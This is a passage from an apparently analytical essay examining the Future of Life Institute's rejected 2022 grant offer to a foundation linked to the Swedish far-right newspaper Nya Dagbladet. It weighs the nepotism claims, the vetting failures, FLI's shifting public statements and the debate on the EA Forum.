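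Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark could both have withdrawn and left the decision to the other three members, a majority of the board. FLI's filing for 2021 lists weekly hours of 15 for Tegmark, 15 for Aguirre, 10 for Chita-Tegmark, and one each for Tallinn and Viktoriya Krakovna, so the couple accounted for 25 of the board's 42 hours. If the hours were similar in 2022, their withdrawal would have left most of the work to Aguirre.

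It is not known who evaluated the proposal, or whether the board voted on it before Tegmark signed the letter of intent. Chita-Tegmark may have had nothing to do with it. Tegmark did not stay out of the matter completely, because he signed the letter and offered himself as the contact for questions. He also belonged to the three-person grants team. His colleagues could have made the decision without him, but if he had stepped aside, one of them would normally have signed the letter.

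ProPublica notes that FLI's 2022 tax filing reported "conflict of interest transactions", but gives no details. The note is most likely unrelated to the grant offer, because FLI paid the Nya Dagbladet Foundation nothing.

### The evidence for and against favouritism

Nobody has produced direct evidence that Shapiro recommended the proposal, or that Tegmark supported it for his brother's sake. The suspicion rests mainly on coincidence. FLI received scores of proposals from around the world in 2022, and this one came from the editors of a small newspaper that Tegmark's brother wrote for. One forum reader argued that FLI could have let a far-right newspaper through by accident if many had applied, but that the personal connection made an accident less plausible. This argument is fair, especially since FLI has named no other far-right newspaper that applied.

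The connection could still have led to the application without any action by Shapiro. The newspaper carried the podcast on which Tegmark had been a guest, and he was famous in Sweden, so its editors could easily have learned of FLI and applied on their own. The family tie would then help explain why they approached FLI, but not why FLI approved the proposal.

Shapiro's refusal to comment is weak evidence, because people avoid reporters' questions for many reasons. FLI's silence about his role is more significant. After a reader asked about that role, FLI wrote a long reply specifically about nepotism but did not deny that Shapiro had been involved, which would have taken one sentence. It may have had something awkward to hide, or its lawyers may have advised it to say as little as possible.

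There is also evidence against favouritism. By FLI's account, Shapiro stood to gain no money, and a media project fitted the institute's stated aims. FLI says that it rejected the proposal in November, before Expo's first questions. It would have been less likely to do so if Tegmark had cared mainly about pleasing his brother. One reader suggested that Tegmark might not have associated his brother with this newspaper, since Shapiro had worked for much more prominent outlets.

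Another reader drew a similar conclusion from Shapiro's articles, in which scepticism about vaccines seemed to be a recurring theme. The reader argued that if FLI had approved the grant because of Shapiro, the newspaper's vaccine scepticism would not have surprised the institute. This argument is of limited use because FLI said it rejected the grant because of ethnopluralism, not vaccines. Tegmark could have known his brother's views on vaccines without knowing the newspaper's views on ethnicity.

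The most plausible explanation is that the family connection made the newspaper seem more trustworthy than it was. FLI may have checked the applicants less carefully because the president's brother wrote for them, even if nobody intended to do him a favour. This would explain both the unlikely choice of recipient and the later rejection, but it is a guess without a record of how the proposal reached FLI and who assessed it.

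Some forum readers also considered the family's Jewish ancestry. A biography on the website of EPFL, a Swiss university, describes Tegmark's father, the mathematician Harold S. Shapiro, as Jewish and American-born. One reader said they would be surprised if someone with Per Shapiro's surname had known about the newspaper's antisemitic articles before writing for it. Another guessed that he knew he had "some strange bedfellows" but cared more about promoting anti-vaccine and populist views. After FLI's statement, a third reader argued that people of Jewish descent, even very conservative ones, rarely support neo-Nazis, and that the brothers should be presumed innocent.

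Tegmark, the son of a Jewish father, had no obvious reason to knowingly finance editors who accused Jews of inventing mass murder, although ancestry does not determine anyone's opinions. The argument gives some support to FLI's claim that it did not know how extreme the newspaper was. It is much less useful on the question of favouritism, since Tegmark could have trusted the newspaper because of his brother without knowing about its antisemitism.

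## How the vetting missed the newspaper's record

A family connection may explain why FLI trusted the newspaper's editors, but vetting is meant to test that kind of trust. FLI says it checked the applicants before telling them that it intended to fund them, and again afterwards. The proposal passed the first check but failed the second.

### The seven stages

The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s statement of 18 January 2023 divides its grantmaking into seven stages. The table shows how far this proposal got, based on what FLI has disclosed.

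| Stage | What FLI does | The foundation's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Receipt | Receives the proposal | Date not disclosed |
| 2. Initial vetting | Evaluates the proposal and vets it | Passed |
| 3. Decision | Decides that it intends to make a grant | In favour, by August 2022 |
| 4. Notice | Tells the applicant of its intention, often by informal email | August 2022, with a letter of intent at the applicant's request |
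| 5. Due diligence | Makes further checks on the applicant | Rejected in November 2022, on FLI's word |
| 6. Grant agreement | Sends a binding contract for both sides to sign | Not reached |
| 7. Payment | Pays the money | Not reached |

The early stages may have gone quickly. The foundation held its first meeting on 1 August, so if the editors applied after that date, FLI received the proposal, vetted it, decided in its favour and told them in at most 31 days. They could also have applied earlier, while still planning the foundation. FLI has not disclosed who carried out either check or how long each took.

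FLI published this list to defend itself. By then the distinction between the two checks was important to its case, because FLI could admit that the initial vetting had failed and still maintain that the process as a whole had succeeded. That is no reason to think FLI invented the stages, but the list is a summary written afterwards, not rules that outsiders could have read in August 2022.

### FLI's two explanations

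FLI gives two reasons why it did not immediately see how extreme the newspaper was, and says there were others. One is that the newspaper plays down its extremism. Neither that extremism nor the newspaper's "historical relationships", presumably its link to the National Democrats, was evident to FLI from the website or the proposal. Tegmark gave VICE World News the same explanation, with the qualification "at least not to us".

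This is partly true. The newspaper called itself an independent daily, and the foundation's stated purpose would suit any press charity. The publishers still present themselves this way. In 2025 Expo found that their English-language site, The Nordic Times, introduced itself as "completely independent" and as part of the Aeon Media Group. The site described the group as the leading Nordic group for independent media, though its only other outlet was Nya Dagbladet.

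An applicant controls the content of its website and proposal, and few extremists seeking money from an American charity will describe themselves as extremists in either. A check limited to these two sources will therefore miss most of them. FLI's explanation suggests that its initial vetting went little further.

The other reason FLI gives is that public debate has deteriorated so far, with so much "casual name-calling", that many accusations of this type turn out to be doubtful. It adds that its own due diligence confirmed that such labels "can be accurate". Some people sympathised with the argument, including an EA Forum reader who wrote that they reacted with doubt to any story with "far-right" in the headline.

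FLI's second reason, that the label "far-right" is overused, can explain the mistake only if the people who vetted the proposal had seen the newspaper called far-right. In that case they had a warning in August and chose not to pursue it, which FLI does not seem to have meant to imply. FLI also says that it was "simply not aware" of the newspaper's extreme nature. That could be true whether or not the vetters had seen the label, since people who dismiss an accusation remain unaware that it is true.

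Overusing a label makes it less informative, but not worthless. Suppose nine out of ten newspapers called far-right did not deserve the label. A grantmaker that spent twenty minutes checking each of ten such applicants would find the one that did in three hours and twenty minutes, which is little time to spend when the grant is $100,000. Some of the available information was also factual, such as whether an editor had once held a leading position in a particular party.

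### What a search in August 2022 would have shown

After FLI's statement appeared, a forum reader who had worked in due diligence tried the check that FLI ought to have made. The reader explained that professional due diligence involves much more than an internet search, but often starts with one. A search for the newspaper's name brought up the Swedish Wikipedia article about it. The reader ran the autumn 2022 version through Google Translate and followed up some of the references. This took about twenty minutes, including writing the comment.

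To apply this to August, one has to remove whatever Wikipedia's editors added later. Another reader found that the passages on the Nordic Resistance Movement, vaccine scepticism and pseudoscience date from 14 September 2022, a week after the probable date of the letter of intent. Three warning signs remain:

- The article linked the newspaper to the National Democrats.
- It described the newspaper as ethnopluralist.
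- It mentioned at least one columnist known for antisemitic conspiracy theories.

The first two signs support each other. The National Democrats, who also called themselves ethnopluralist, broke away from the Sweden Democrats in 2001, after that party had expelled their founders for their radicalism. A vetter who had never heard the word "ethnopluralist" could have learned what kind of politics it meant from the National Democrats' history.

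Wikipedia's editors had cited the newspaper's own "about" page for the ethnopluralist label, but the former due diligence researcher could not find the term on the current page or in an archived copy. A hurried vetter might have concluded that the newspaper's enemies had written the article. The researcher thought that checking even a few of the other references would have ruled this out.

A vetter could also have read the newspaper's own articles. One forum reader, who knew nothing about Nya Dagbladet and had only limited Swedish, used machine translation to check how it wrote about Jews. The reader found an editorial on Holocaust Remembrance Day, almost certainly the one by Andersson that disputes the Holocaust. Another reader linked to a page on the newspaper's site that collects its articles tagged *Förintelsen*, the Swedish word for the Holocaust. The editorial had been online since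 January 2020 and would have given FLI, which condemns antisemitism, enough reason to reject the grant without relying on anyone else's description of the newspaper.

A search for press coverage could have turned up a different kind of problem, one any prospective funder would want to know about: how the newspaper had treated a funder that turned it down. According to Expo, the Swedish Press and Broadcasting Authority rejected the newspaper's application for public funding in 2020. The newspaper responded with a series of articles that named and pictured individual officials, and Dagens Nyheter, a leading Swedish daily, reported that staff at the authority felt menaced. A twenty-minute search is less certain to have found this report, since the vetter would have had to look through Swedish news coverage as well as the first few results.

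Per Shapiro, the brother of FLI president Max Tegmark, had also written about the newspaper's reputation. The reader with limited Swedish found his 2021 commentary "Den extrema högern" ("The extreme right"). In the reader's summary, Shapiro complained that people on social media had accused him of writing for a far-right newspaper, and replied that Sweden's biggest newspaper was much further to the right because its editor-in-chief supported American war crimes and the Israeli occupation. Shapiro therefore knew about the label and thought that people misused it, which is very close to FLI's second reason. There is no evidence that Tegmark read the commentary or that FLI took its view from Shapiro, but a single question to Shapiro about the newspaper's reputation would probably have brought up the accusation.

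Several other items do not belong in the reconstruction. The English Wikipedia article, which mentions Holocaust conspiracy theories in its opening lines, dates from 15 January 2023, two days after Expo revealed the letter of intent. The newspaper's article based on a forged American document, and perhaps Per Nordin's endorsement of the Nordic Resistance Movement, also came too late for a check in August. Critics who cited all of this in January 2023 had a much easier task than FLI's vetters in August.

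The lack of an English article was less of an obstacle because Tegmark could have read the editorial in Swedish. According to a biography on a Singapore government website, he is a native of Stockholm who earned degrees there before leaving Sweden in 1990. His background would have helped him less with the newspaper's history, because he had been abroad for eleven years when the National Democrats formed and for twenty-two when Andersson founded Nya Dagbladet. The party never won a seat in parliament, so he could easily have missed it. FLI's other staff could have used machine translation, which one reader described as working well between Swedish and English.

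Hindsight makes any such reconstruction look easier than the original task. The readers knew there was something to find, and one of them went straight to the subject of Jews because Expo had already raised it. Search results also vary over time and between countries. But the first step, entering the applicant's name in a search engine, requires no suspicion. The foundation was only weeks old and had no record of its own, so the obvious thing to look up was the newspaper it was named after. FLI did look at the newspaper, since it says its initial research classified it politically.

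The number of proposals is not much of an excuse either. FLI received "scores" of them in 2022. Checking a hundred applicants for twenty minutes each would have taken one person about 33 hours, less than a working week, and FLI could have saved most of that time by checking only the applicants it was inclined to fund.

FLI says it was "blindsided" in the autumn by facts about the newspaper, and its only example is that it found ethnopluralism endorsed there. If the former due diligence researcher's reconstruction is right, the word "ethnopluralism" was already present in August in the article that comes up in a search for the newspaper's name, which makes the vetting failure harder to excuse.

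### How the website looked to other readers

Several people who looked at Nya Dagbladet's website in January 2023 reacted much as FLI says it did. One described it as a somewhat milder, less sensational version of Breitbart News, the American right-wing site. The top stories that day included the newspaper's frozen bank account, a former bank chief's connection to Jeffrey Epstein, shoplifting in Sweden, and a record number of calls to a child abuse hotline. Another reader placed the newspaper only slightly beyond the New York Post and thought its homepage did not look like that of a neo-Nazi organisation. A third found many of the front-page articles "kooky" but none racist.

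A fourth reader scanned the front page on two successive days. The reader noticed plenty of hostility to vaccines, immigration and Ukraine, and an old article promoting conspiracy theories about the 11 September 2001 attacks, but nothing that suggested Holocaust denial or neo-Nazism. Some items were harmless, such as a report on the culling of 165,000 chickens because of salmonella.

These readers' impressions are good evidence that someone could visit the site and miss its antisemitism. They are better evidence than FLI's own word, because the readers had no mistake to excuse and had already seen Expo's description of the newspaper. They support FLI's claim of ignorance by making it less likely that whoever assessed the proposal knew what the editors thought about Jews.

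They do much less to justify the assessment. All four readers noticed something that should have made a funder cautious, and one of them could not imagine a good reason for the grant. The reader who scanned the front page twice had not read any opinion pieces, which contained the worst material. Someone who did read them found articles claiming that the last American presidential election had been stolen, an editorial arguing that Russian shelling did not target civilians, and a piece saying that the image of slavery "needs nuance". The front page may also have been unusually tame that week. One reader suspected that the newspaper had toned down its content because it risked losing its bank account.

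An institute deciding whether to give $100,000 to a newspaper's editors has reason to read their editorials. These show what the editors want readers to believe, which is harder to tell from a front page that mainly reports the day's events.

### Whether the due diligence worked

FLI maintains that its later check "worked as intended". If its account is accurate, that is true in the most important sense, because FLI found out who the editors were before it paid them. The result was also honest in one respect, because FLI had already put its intention to award the grant in writing, and an organisation that cared only about avoiding embarrassment might have quietly let the grant go ahead.

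It is more doubtful whether the process worked as designed. An employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a leading organisation in the effective altruism movement, raised the main objection on the EA Forum in a personal capacity. The employee guessed that due diligence usually covers formalities, such as whether the funder can legally pay the recipient and whether the recipient is who they claim to be, while the earlier evaluation considers whether the grant is a good idea. The employee also pointed out that regularly announcing grants and then withdrawing them would be a great nuisance, because applicants might change their plans in expectation of the money and the funder would have to explain why it had changed its mind.

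If that guess is right, the due diligence stage caught a problem it was not meant to catch. Someone who ran a nonprofit illustrated this with a hypothetical about Open Philanthropy, which sometimes recommends a grant and leaves another organisation to handle the practical side, including due diligence. If Open Philanthropy recommended $100,000 for Infowars, the American conspiracy site, and withdrew after the other organisation's checks, people would be glad the checks had worked but would still want to know how Open Philanthropy had come to recommend Infowars.

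Another AI funder works in a broadly similar order. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* explains that one assessor examines each application's benefits, drawbacks and cost and scores it from −5 to +5. Other fund managers then add their own scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average passes a threshold of roughly 2.5 to 3. Approved grants then go to other reviewers for due diligence. This supports FLI on one point, that a funder can approve a grant before due diligence. It also supports the objection, because the first assessment covers a grant's drawbacks, and a newspaper's disputing the Holocaust would be a serious one by any standard. Several people also have to score the application before the fund approves it.

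FLI's own list is ambiguous about when the newspaper's ideology should have been checked. FLI calls the later stage "further due diligence on grantee", which suggests that this stage covers who the applicants are as well as whether FLI can legally pay them. If so, the newspaper's ideology was a proper subject for that stage. But "further" implies that some due diligence should already have taken place, and FLI accepts that its initial vetting fell short. Leaving the more demanding checks until later can save a funder time on applicants it will reject anyway, but this does not explain why FLI skipped a simple check, or why it put its approval in writing before the more demanding ones were complete.

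The most useful missing fact is how often FLI rejects proposals at the due diligence stage, for which it has given no figure. The employee who raised the objection said that regular rejections at that stage would be a reason to think nothing had gone very wrong in this case. Another reader replied by quoting FLI's remark that it often announces its intention by informal email, but this doesn't show how many applicants it later turns down. If FLI had rejected, say, five of the previous fifty applicants at this stage, the November decision would look routine. If it had never rejected anyone then, something unusual probably prompted the closer look, and FLI could not count on that happening again.

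The later check was also easier than the initial vetting. By November the forged-document article and Nordin's endorsement were both public, and Wikipedia's editors had expanded the Swedish article, so a search of the same length would have found more than in August. This counts slightly in favour of the people who did the initial vetting, and it means the later check may have succeeded partly because of the delay.

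FLI's due diligence found enough to justify the rejection, but it probably missed the worst of the newspaper's record, which would have made the decision obvious. FLI gave ethnopluralism as the example of what it had found, which would be a strange choice if it had also found an editorial disputing the Holocaust or an appeal to vote for neo-Nazis. FLI says it learned of worse material only later, from others. Its first public response in January 2023 disputed the description "pro-Nazi", which suggests that it did not yet know how strong the evidence was.

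### The evidence for the November rejection

FLI's defence of its due diligence depends on when it rejected the proposal. Its own checks prevented the grant if it did so in November, but Expo deserves the credit if it did so only after Expo's questions arrived on 15 December.

All the direct evidence of when FLI decided against the grant comes from FLI or people speaking for it. In its statement, FLI says it informed the foundation in November that there would be no grant, and Tegmark told VICE World News the same. The earliest known claim about the order of events is in a letter that FLI's law firm, Dentons, sent to Expo two days before Christmas. The firm wrote that "FLI and its Board" had made the decision before Expo's inquiries and after detailed due diligence, and that any suggestion to the contrary would be false. The passages Expo quotes from the letter do not give a month. FLI named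 November publicly on 16 January 2023, in an addition to its first response on the EA Forum.

A law firm's letter is slightly stronger evidence than a press statement, because lawyers risk their professional standing if they knowingly make a false claim. But Dentons was passing on what its client had told it, so the letter is not independent confirmation.

Only the foundation could confirm that FLI told it in November that the grant had been rejected. Andersson, its chairman, refused to answer Expo's questions and declined to comment to VICE, so FLI's account remains unconfirmed. But inventing the account would have been risky for FLI, because Andersson could have disproved it by publishing their correspondence.

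FLI made no payment in the eight weeks between the foundation's registration and Expo's first questions. That also fits FLI's account, though an ordinary administrative delay would explain it too.

FLI's account is therefore more likely than not to be true, but the published evidence does not prove it. One reader on the EA Forum suggested that an independent third party read the correspondence and confirm the order of events, so that FLI would not have to publish its emails with an applicant. Another reader, who had made the comparison with Infowars, wanted FLI to publish the November correspondence itself. A single dated message would be enough to settle the question, even with names and personal details removed, but neither FLI nor the foundation is known to have released one.

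## What the institute told Expo and the public

FLI's November correspondence remains unpublished, so comparing FLI's account with its other statements is one of the few ways to test it. FLI and its lawyers answered questions about the grant several times between 15 December 2022 and 19 January 2023. Tegmark first denied that FLI had approved any such grant. Five weeks later, FLI had acknowledged the letter of intent, given a reason for rejecting the proposal and expressed regret, but it had not explained the denial.

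### The replies to Expo in December

Expo emailed Tegmark in mid-December to ask why FLI had decided to finance Nya Dagbladet. He replied, "We have not approved grants to any person or organization in Scandinavia." He called Expo's information incorrect, and asked where it came from and where the foundation claimed to have such an agreement. Expo then showed him the letter of intent with his signature, and he stopped answering.

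Tegmark did not mention in this reply that the foundation had applied, that FLI had liked its proposal or that he had signed a letter confirming a grant. He also left out the rejection, although by FLI's account it had happened only two to six weeks earlier. This omission is slight evidence against the November date, because if FLI had recently turned the foundation down, saying so would have been easy and would have reflected well on him.

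FLI later described the reply in two ways, and neither matches the words that Expo printed. In its first public statement, and again near the start of its full statement of 18 January, FLI said it had told Expo the same day that it "had decided not to fund the project now or at any later time". Later in the full statement, it said it had answered on 15 December that it had not paid the foundation any money and did not plan to. The second version is almost exactly what Aguirre wrote three days later, so FLI may have confused the two emails when drafting the statement.

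Expo may also have printed only part of Tegmark's reply. FLI mentioned unspecified "other issues" with the article, but it neither accused Expo of cutting the email nor published it in full.

The denial could be literally true. FLI later defined approval as requiring a signed contract, and by that definition it never approved this grant. If FLI had rejected the proposal in November, it also had no approved grant to the foundation on 15 December. Expo had asked why FLI had decided to finance the newspaper, and after a rejection Tegmark could fairly have answered that FLI had made no such decision.

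However, "have not approved" normally covers the past as well as the present, and Tegmark had written in the letter of intent that FLI "has approved a grant" to this foundation. At least one of the two statements was therefore inaccurate in its ordinary sense. If the letter overstated how far the decision had gone, the denial was closer to the truth, but it was still misleading, because a reporter who had only Tegmark's email would have concluded that the foundation had invented its American donor.

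Tegmark's mother died on the day that FLI says Expo's questions arrived, which is a strong reason not to read too much into his wording. He may have written carelessly or in distress. But FLI did not correct the denial in the 34 days before it published its full statement, and that statement described the reply inaccurately.

When Tegmark stopped answering, Expo wrote to FLI's other board members and its grants team. Aguirre replied on 18 December: "I can confirm that FLI hasn't paid any money to the organization you mention". He added that FLI did not plan to pay any. His answer was more cautious than Tegmark's because he denied payment but not approval. He did not address Expo's questions about the letter of intent. He asked Expo to send further questions to Tegmark, and said Tegmark had probably stopped responding because of personal circumstances.

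A few days later Expo asked Aguirre whether someone else could answer in Tegmark's place. Two days before Christmas, the law firm Dentons replied by letter. It repeated that FLI had paid nothing and had no plans to pay, and also claimed that the board had decided this after due diligence and before Expo's inquiries.

Dentons thereby conceded that FLI had considered funding the foundation, since FLI would otherwise have had no reason to investigate it. Tegmark and Aguirre had not conceded this. The passages that Expo quotes do not explain the decision or the letter of intent. If the board had rejected the grant, Aguirre presumably knew, as one of its five members, but he did not mention a rejection in his email to Expo.

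Dentons asked Expo to send all further communications to the firm. On 28 December it wrote that it would respond to Expo's questions "in due course". Expo published its article 16 days later without hearing anything more.

### The first public statement

Tegmark posted FLI's first public statement as a comment on the EA Forum on 14 January 2023. The date comes from a timeline that Rob Bensinger, who worked in communications at another AI safety organisation, compiled in the discussion under *FLI FAQ on the rejected grant proposal controversy*. He puts the comment at 6:39 pm Pacific time, early morning on 15 January in Sweden, just under 42 hours after Expo published its article. Forum users later argued about whether they had demanded an answer too quickly.

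FLI acknowledged in the statement that the foundation had applied for money for a media project, and that it had been "initially positive" before rejecting the proposal because of what its due diligence had uncovered. FLI did not say what it had uncovered, and did not mention the $100,000 or the letter of intent, which was the main document in Expo's article. Someone who read only this statement would have thought that FLI had liked a proposal, looked into it further and declined. Four days later, FLI reused the "initially positive" sentence in its full statement but added the words "and wrote a letter of intent to this effect".

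FLI used much of the first statement to criticise its critics. It wrote that it "makes no apologies" for engaging with people across the political spectrum and would continue even if criticised by people "who may have their own agendas". This was poorly worded for a statement about editors who had disputed the Holocaust, because it left unclear whether FLI was willing to engage with them. FLI ended by declaring its opposition to racism, bigotry, bias, injustice and discrimination, but it did not mention Nazism there or apply the condemnation to the newspaper.

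### Musk's name in the headline

Expo's headline described FLI as an "Elon Musk-funded nonprofit", run by an MIT professor, that had offered to finance a "Swedish pro-nazi group". In the first statement, Tegmark called this a "clickbait title" and the reference to Musk "unfair and misleading". He argued that Musk was only one of many prominent people who had supported FLI and had no role in its grant decisions.

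The description was accurate, since Musk had given FLI $14 million and was one of its external advisers, but the complaint has some merit. Musk's gifts were tiny compared with Buterin's, and there is no evidence that Musk knew about the proposal. Expo mentions Musk's $4 million as an example of FLI's funding but does not mention Buterin, so readers could easily have taken Musk for the main donor. A headline that links a famous man's money to a pro-Nazi group can also make readers suspect that he was involved.

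Expo had an obvious journalistic reason to emphasize Musk, because far more people had heard of him than of FLI. VICE World News also put him in its headline and opened with his donations, but it named Buterin as another prominent donor and asked both men for comment. Neither responded.

FLI left the complaint about Musk out of its full statement, though Tegmark repeated it to VICE. The complaint did not explain why FLI had promised the money, which was what its critics mainly wanted to know.

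### The Swedish government and press support

FLI's main argument against the label "pro-Nazi" was that Sweden's former center-left government apparently did not share Expo's view. According to Tegmark's post, that government had certified the foundation as charitable and given the newspaper $30,000 in 2021, while FLI had given it nothing.

The point about certification rested on a misreading of what registration means, and it also conflicts with the dates. Ulf Kristersson's centre-right coalition replaced the centre-left government on 18 October 2022, and the county board registered the foundation on 20 October. The change of government would not have mattered in any case, because the county board made the decision and Sweden's constitution bars ministers from telling an authority how to decide an individual case.

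The money was granted under a Social Democratic government, since the party led Sweden throughout 2021. But it was press support, a state subsidy that news outlets apply for, and the recipients are chosen by a media support board attached to the Swedish Press and Broadcasting Authority, not by ministers. In *Svar på fråga 2025/26:272 av Markus Wiechel (SD) Presstöd*, a written answer to parliament, Culture Minister Liljestrand (2025) explained that the board decides independently and that she neither could nor should comment on any outlet's right to support. She was describing a scheme that began in 2024, but the board also decided on applications under the earlier rules.

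Most of those rules are about what kind of outlet is applying, not its opinions. Svensk författningssamling's *Förordning om ändring i mediestödsförordningen (2018:2053)* (2021), a government ordinance of April 2021, requires an outlet to:

- devote at least half of its content to editorial material, as opposed to advertising
- produce exclusive news coverage and scrutiny of its own amounting to at least a fifth of its content
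- be available to the general public
- have its own title, independent editorial resources and a legally responsible publisher
- follow good media ethics.

The authority's detailed regulations (Myndigheten för press, radio och tv, 2021) set further thresholds. An outlet normally needs at least 1,500 regular users and 45 issues a year, and an online newspaper must publish at least 2.25 million characters of editorial text a year. An independent auditor must check many of the figures. None of these conditions concerns ideology, so a far-right newspaper can meet them as easily as any other. One forum reader explained that the support is meant to be politically impartial, and that Swedes sometimes debate whether openly antidemocratic media should be eligible.

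FLI could have made a better argument from another part of the regulations. When distributing money, the board must consider how well an outlet serves the scheme's purpose of strengthening democracy through access to independent, high-quality news. Outlets that encourage crime, spread disinformation or mislead people about science do not count as high-quality, and the board must judge this on their content as a whole. If the board applied this test to Nya Dagbladet in 2021, it presumably found the newspaper's overall content acceptable, which counts in the newspaper's favour.

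The point is weak, however. The test concerns reliability and incitement, so a newspaper could pass it and still support Nazis. The board may also have had little reason to apply it strictly. According to an impact assessment of the regulations, Myndigheten för press, radio och tv's *Föreskrifter om mediestöd* (2021), the board ranks applicants by how well they serve the purpose when they compete for limited money. The size of an award may not reflect quality either, because the authority calculates its general newsroom subsidy as a share of editorial costs. Expo refers only to "various grants", so it is unclear whether the newspaper received this type.

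The authority also approved most applications. According to the impact assessment, it received 216 in its first round of newsroom subsidies, in 2020. It merged 36 of them with other applications from the same outlets, then approved 159 of the remaining 180, or about 88 per cent, and refused 21. A subsidy that so many competing outlets receive cannot sensibly be an endorsement of each one's views.

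The same authority had refused Nya Dagbladet's application in 2020, before accepting a new one the following year. It is not known whether the refusal was one of the 21, or what the board's reasons were, so it does not prove that the authority regarded the newspaper as extremist. In one paragraph, Expo had reported the refusal, the newspaper's hostile articles about named officials, and the award of about $30,000. FLI cited only the award, which helped its case.

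One forum reader suggested, more charitably, that if a centre-left government had also missed the newspaper's extremism, it could not have been very easy to find. This would have been a reasonable excuse for FLI's initial vetting, although the board was checking different things. In its first statement, however, FLI used the subsidy to dispute Expo's description of the newspaper, not to excuse its own mistake. By its own account, FLI had already found in November that the newspaper endorsed ethnopluralism. A newspaper can hold that doctrine without being pro-Nazi, so FLI did not strictly contradict itself. But it cited the state subsidy to reassure readers while withholding the discovery that had led it to reject the grant.

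### The changes of 16 and 18 January

FLI changed its public position twice in the next four days, first by adding a paragraph to the forum comment and then by publishing a longer statement on its website.

| | First statement, 14 January | Addition, 16 January | Full statement, 18 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Acknowledged, but described as not binding |
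| Date of rejection | Before Expo's questions | November | November |
| Reason for rejection | Unspecified findings | Unspecified findings | Ethnopluralism, as an example |
| Regret | None | For not understanding the foundation sooner | For possibly damaging supporters' confidence |
| Condemnation | Racism, bigotry and discrimination | "Nazi, neo-Nazi or pro-Nazi" groups and ideologies | Antisemitism, white supremacy and racism |
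| Musk and the Swedish government | Used against Expo | Left in place | Omitted |

The 16 January addition was a large improvement. Tegmark's post now called Nazi groups "despicable" and included a promise that FLI would improve its procedures. But FLI insisted that it had intended the last sentence of the original statement to make its position completely clear, so it presented the new condemnation as a clarification, not a correction. It also kept using the argument about the Swedish government to maintain that this foundation was not a pro-Nazi group.

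In the full statement, FLI left out that argument but did not withdraw it. FLI now acknowledged "how extreme" the newspaper was, but still did not adopt Expo's label. The word "Nazi" does not appear in the statement, although FLI had used it three times in one sentence two days earlier. FLI may simply have wanted to name the prejudices that the newspaper's editors had expressed, including antisemitism. It also no longer referred to Expo by name, calling it "a Swedish website".

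FLI also shifted its regret from the mistake to the effect on its own reputation. On 16 January it regretted its own failure to understand the foundation earlier. Two days later it admitted that its vetting had been insufficient, but what it "deeply" regretted was that it might have shaken its supporters' confidence. The later statement was warmer and also mentioned FLI's "huge distress".

The most useful addition was a reason for the rejection, which was the newspaper's endorsement of ethnopluralism. FLI had not given this reason to Expo in December or in either version of the forum comment. The delay matters because Expo had reported the newspaper's ethnopluralism on 13 January, so FLI could have taken the reason from that article. But an organisation inventing a reason afterwards would probably have chosen something worse from the article, such as Andersson's editorial on the Holocaust,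 so FLI's choice of a milder example makes its explanation more credible.

### The explanation for the delay

In the full statement, FLI attributed its slow response to the absence of its leaders. Tegmark was dealing with the aftermath of his mother's death, the treasurer was on maternity leave, and the secretary had been on a two-week trip overseas. Tegmark also wrote on the EA Forum that he had just returned from his mother's memorial service, which had delayed FLI's statement there.

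There is no good reason to doubt this. Aguirre had mentioned Tegmark's personal circumstances on 18 December, almost four weeks before the article appeared, so FLI did not invent the excuse in response to public criticism. The treasurer was Tegmark's wife, so a birth and a death in the family affected two of FLI's officers at about the same time.

The absences explain why FLI took so long to answer, but not why its answers contained so little. Before Christmas, someone at FLI instructed Dentons and told the firm about the board's decision and the due diligence. That person could also have told Dentons that FLI had rejected the proposal in November because of ethnopluralism, and Dentons could have included that in its letter. Expo would then have had FLI's explanation three weeks before it published. The lawyers may have advised against giving details, but following that advice would still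 have been partly FLI's choice.

### The answers to VICE

VICE World News published Tegmark's emailed replies on 19 January. Most of them repeated the full statement, often word for word. He again blamed a failure of vetting, dated the rejection to November and denied nepotism. VICE does not quote him mentioning ethnopluralism, so its readers learned that FLI had found the foundation incompatible with its values but not what FLI had discovered.

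On the same day, FLI added its note disputing VICE's wording about a revoked grant agreement. FLI did not object to VICE's report that the institute had learned of the newspaper's extremism three months after the offer and then acted immediately.

Tegmark told VICE much more than he had told Expo. He now said that FLI had liked the proposal and had put its intention in writing. VICE does not report asking him about the difference.

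## How critics and defenders judged the institute

The fullest record of how people judged the Future of Life Institute is on the EA Forum, where the institute's post about its statement drew 133 comments. Few people commented publicly elsewhere, so this record shows only how one community reacted.

FLI was not a core organisation of effective altruism. One reader said it was independent, had somewhat similar aims and had always "done their own thing". But some of its supporters also supported the movement, and several readers expected outsiders to blame effective altruism for whatever FLI had done.

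### Why feeling ran high

Two recent scandals had made the forum unusually tense. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed on 8 November 2022, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's biggest donors. Some members thought that people who had doubts about him had kept quiet for too long. In the same week as Expo's article, an old racist email by the philosopher Nick Bostrom became public. Some forum readers praised the honesty of his apology, while others found it badly inadequate. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute, whose name is so similar to FLI's that at least one reader confused the two.

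Many readers had learned from FTX's collapse to ask hard questions early. The Bostrom affair had left some of them, especially those who were not white, wondering how seriously the movement took racism. A report that a well-known AI safety charity had promised money to a pro-Nazi newspaper raised both concerns.

### The charge of haste

Jens Nordmark started the forum's first thread about three and a half hours after Expo published its article. Less than two and a half hours later, Shakeel Hashim, head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), commented that the news was "absolutely horrifying" if true, and said he was speaking for himself. He called it "despicable" if FLI had knowingly agreed to fund a neo-Nazi group, and thought that people who would do so had no place in the community. He wrote that FLI needed to explain fully what had happened and that he did not understand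 why it had not. Readers strongly endorsed the comment.

Commenters grew more suspicious over the next day. The user titotal wrote that if the letter was genuine, someone at FLI was "either grossly incompetent or malicious". Jason, another user, argued that FLI would very likely have spoken up already if it had an innocent explanation, or even a negligent one, so its "stonewalling" suggested something more sinister. Jeff Kaufman replied that organisations often take strangely long to make even obvious statements, because nobody knows who must approve them or the right person is travelling. FLI later explained its own delay similarly.

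Rob Bensinger set out these comments hour by hour in the discussion under *FLI FAQ on the rejected grant proposal controversy*. He pointed out that Hashim had asked at 9:46 a.m. in Boston, near FLI's base, why FLI was silent, six hours after the article appeared. Bensinger called the speed that readers demanded "frankly absurd" and thought those readers owed several apologies. As a casual reader, he had not noticed how new the article was, and the comments had made him think FLI was taking oddly long to reply. He also argued that readers had left FLI no good way to respond by demanding an answer that was both immediate and complete.

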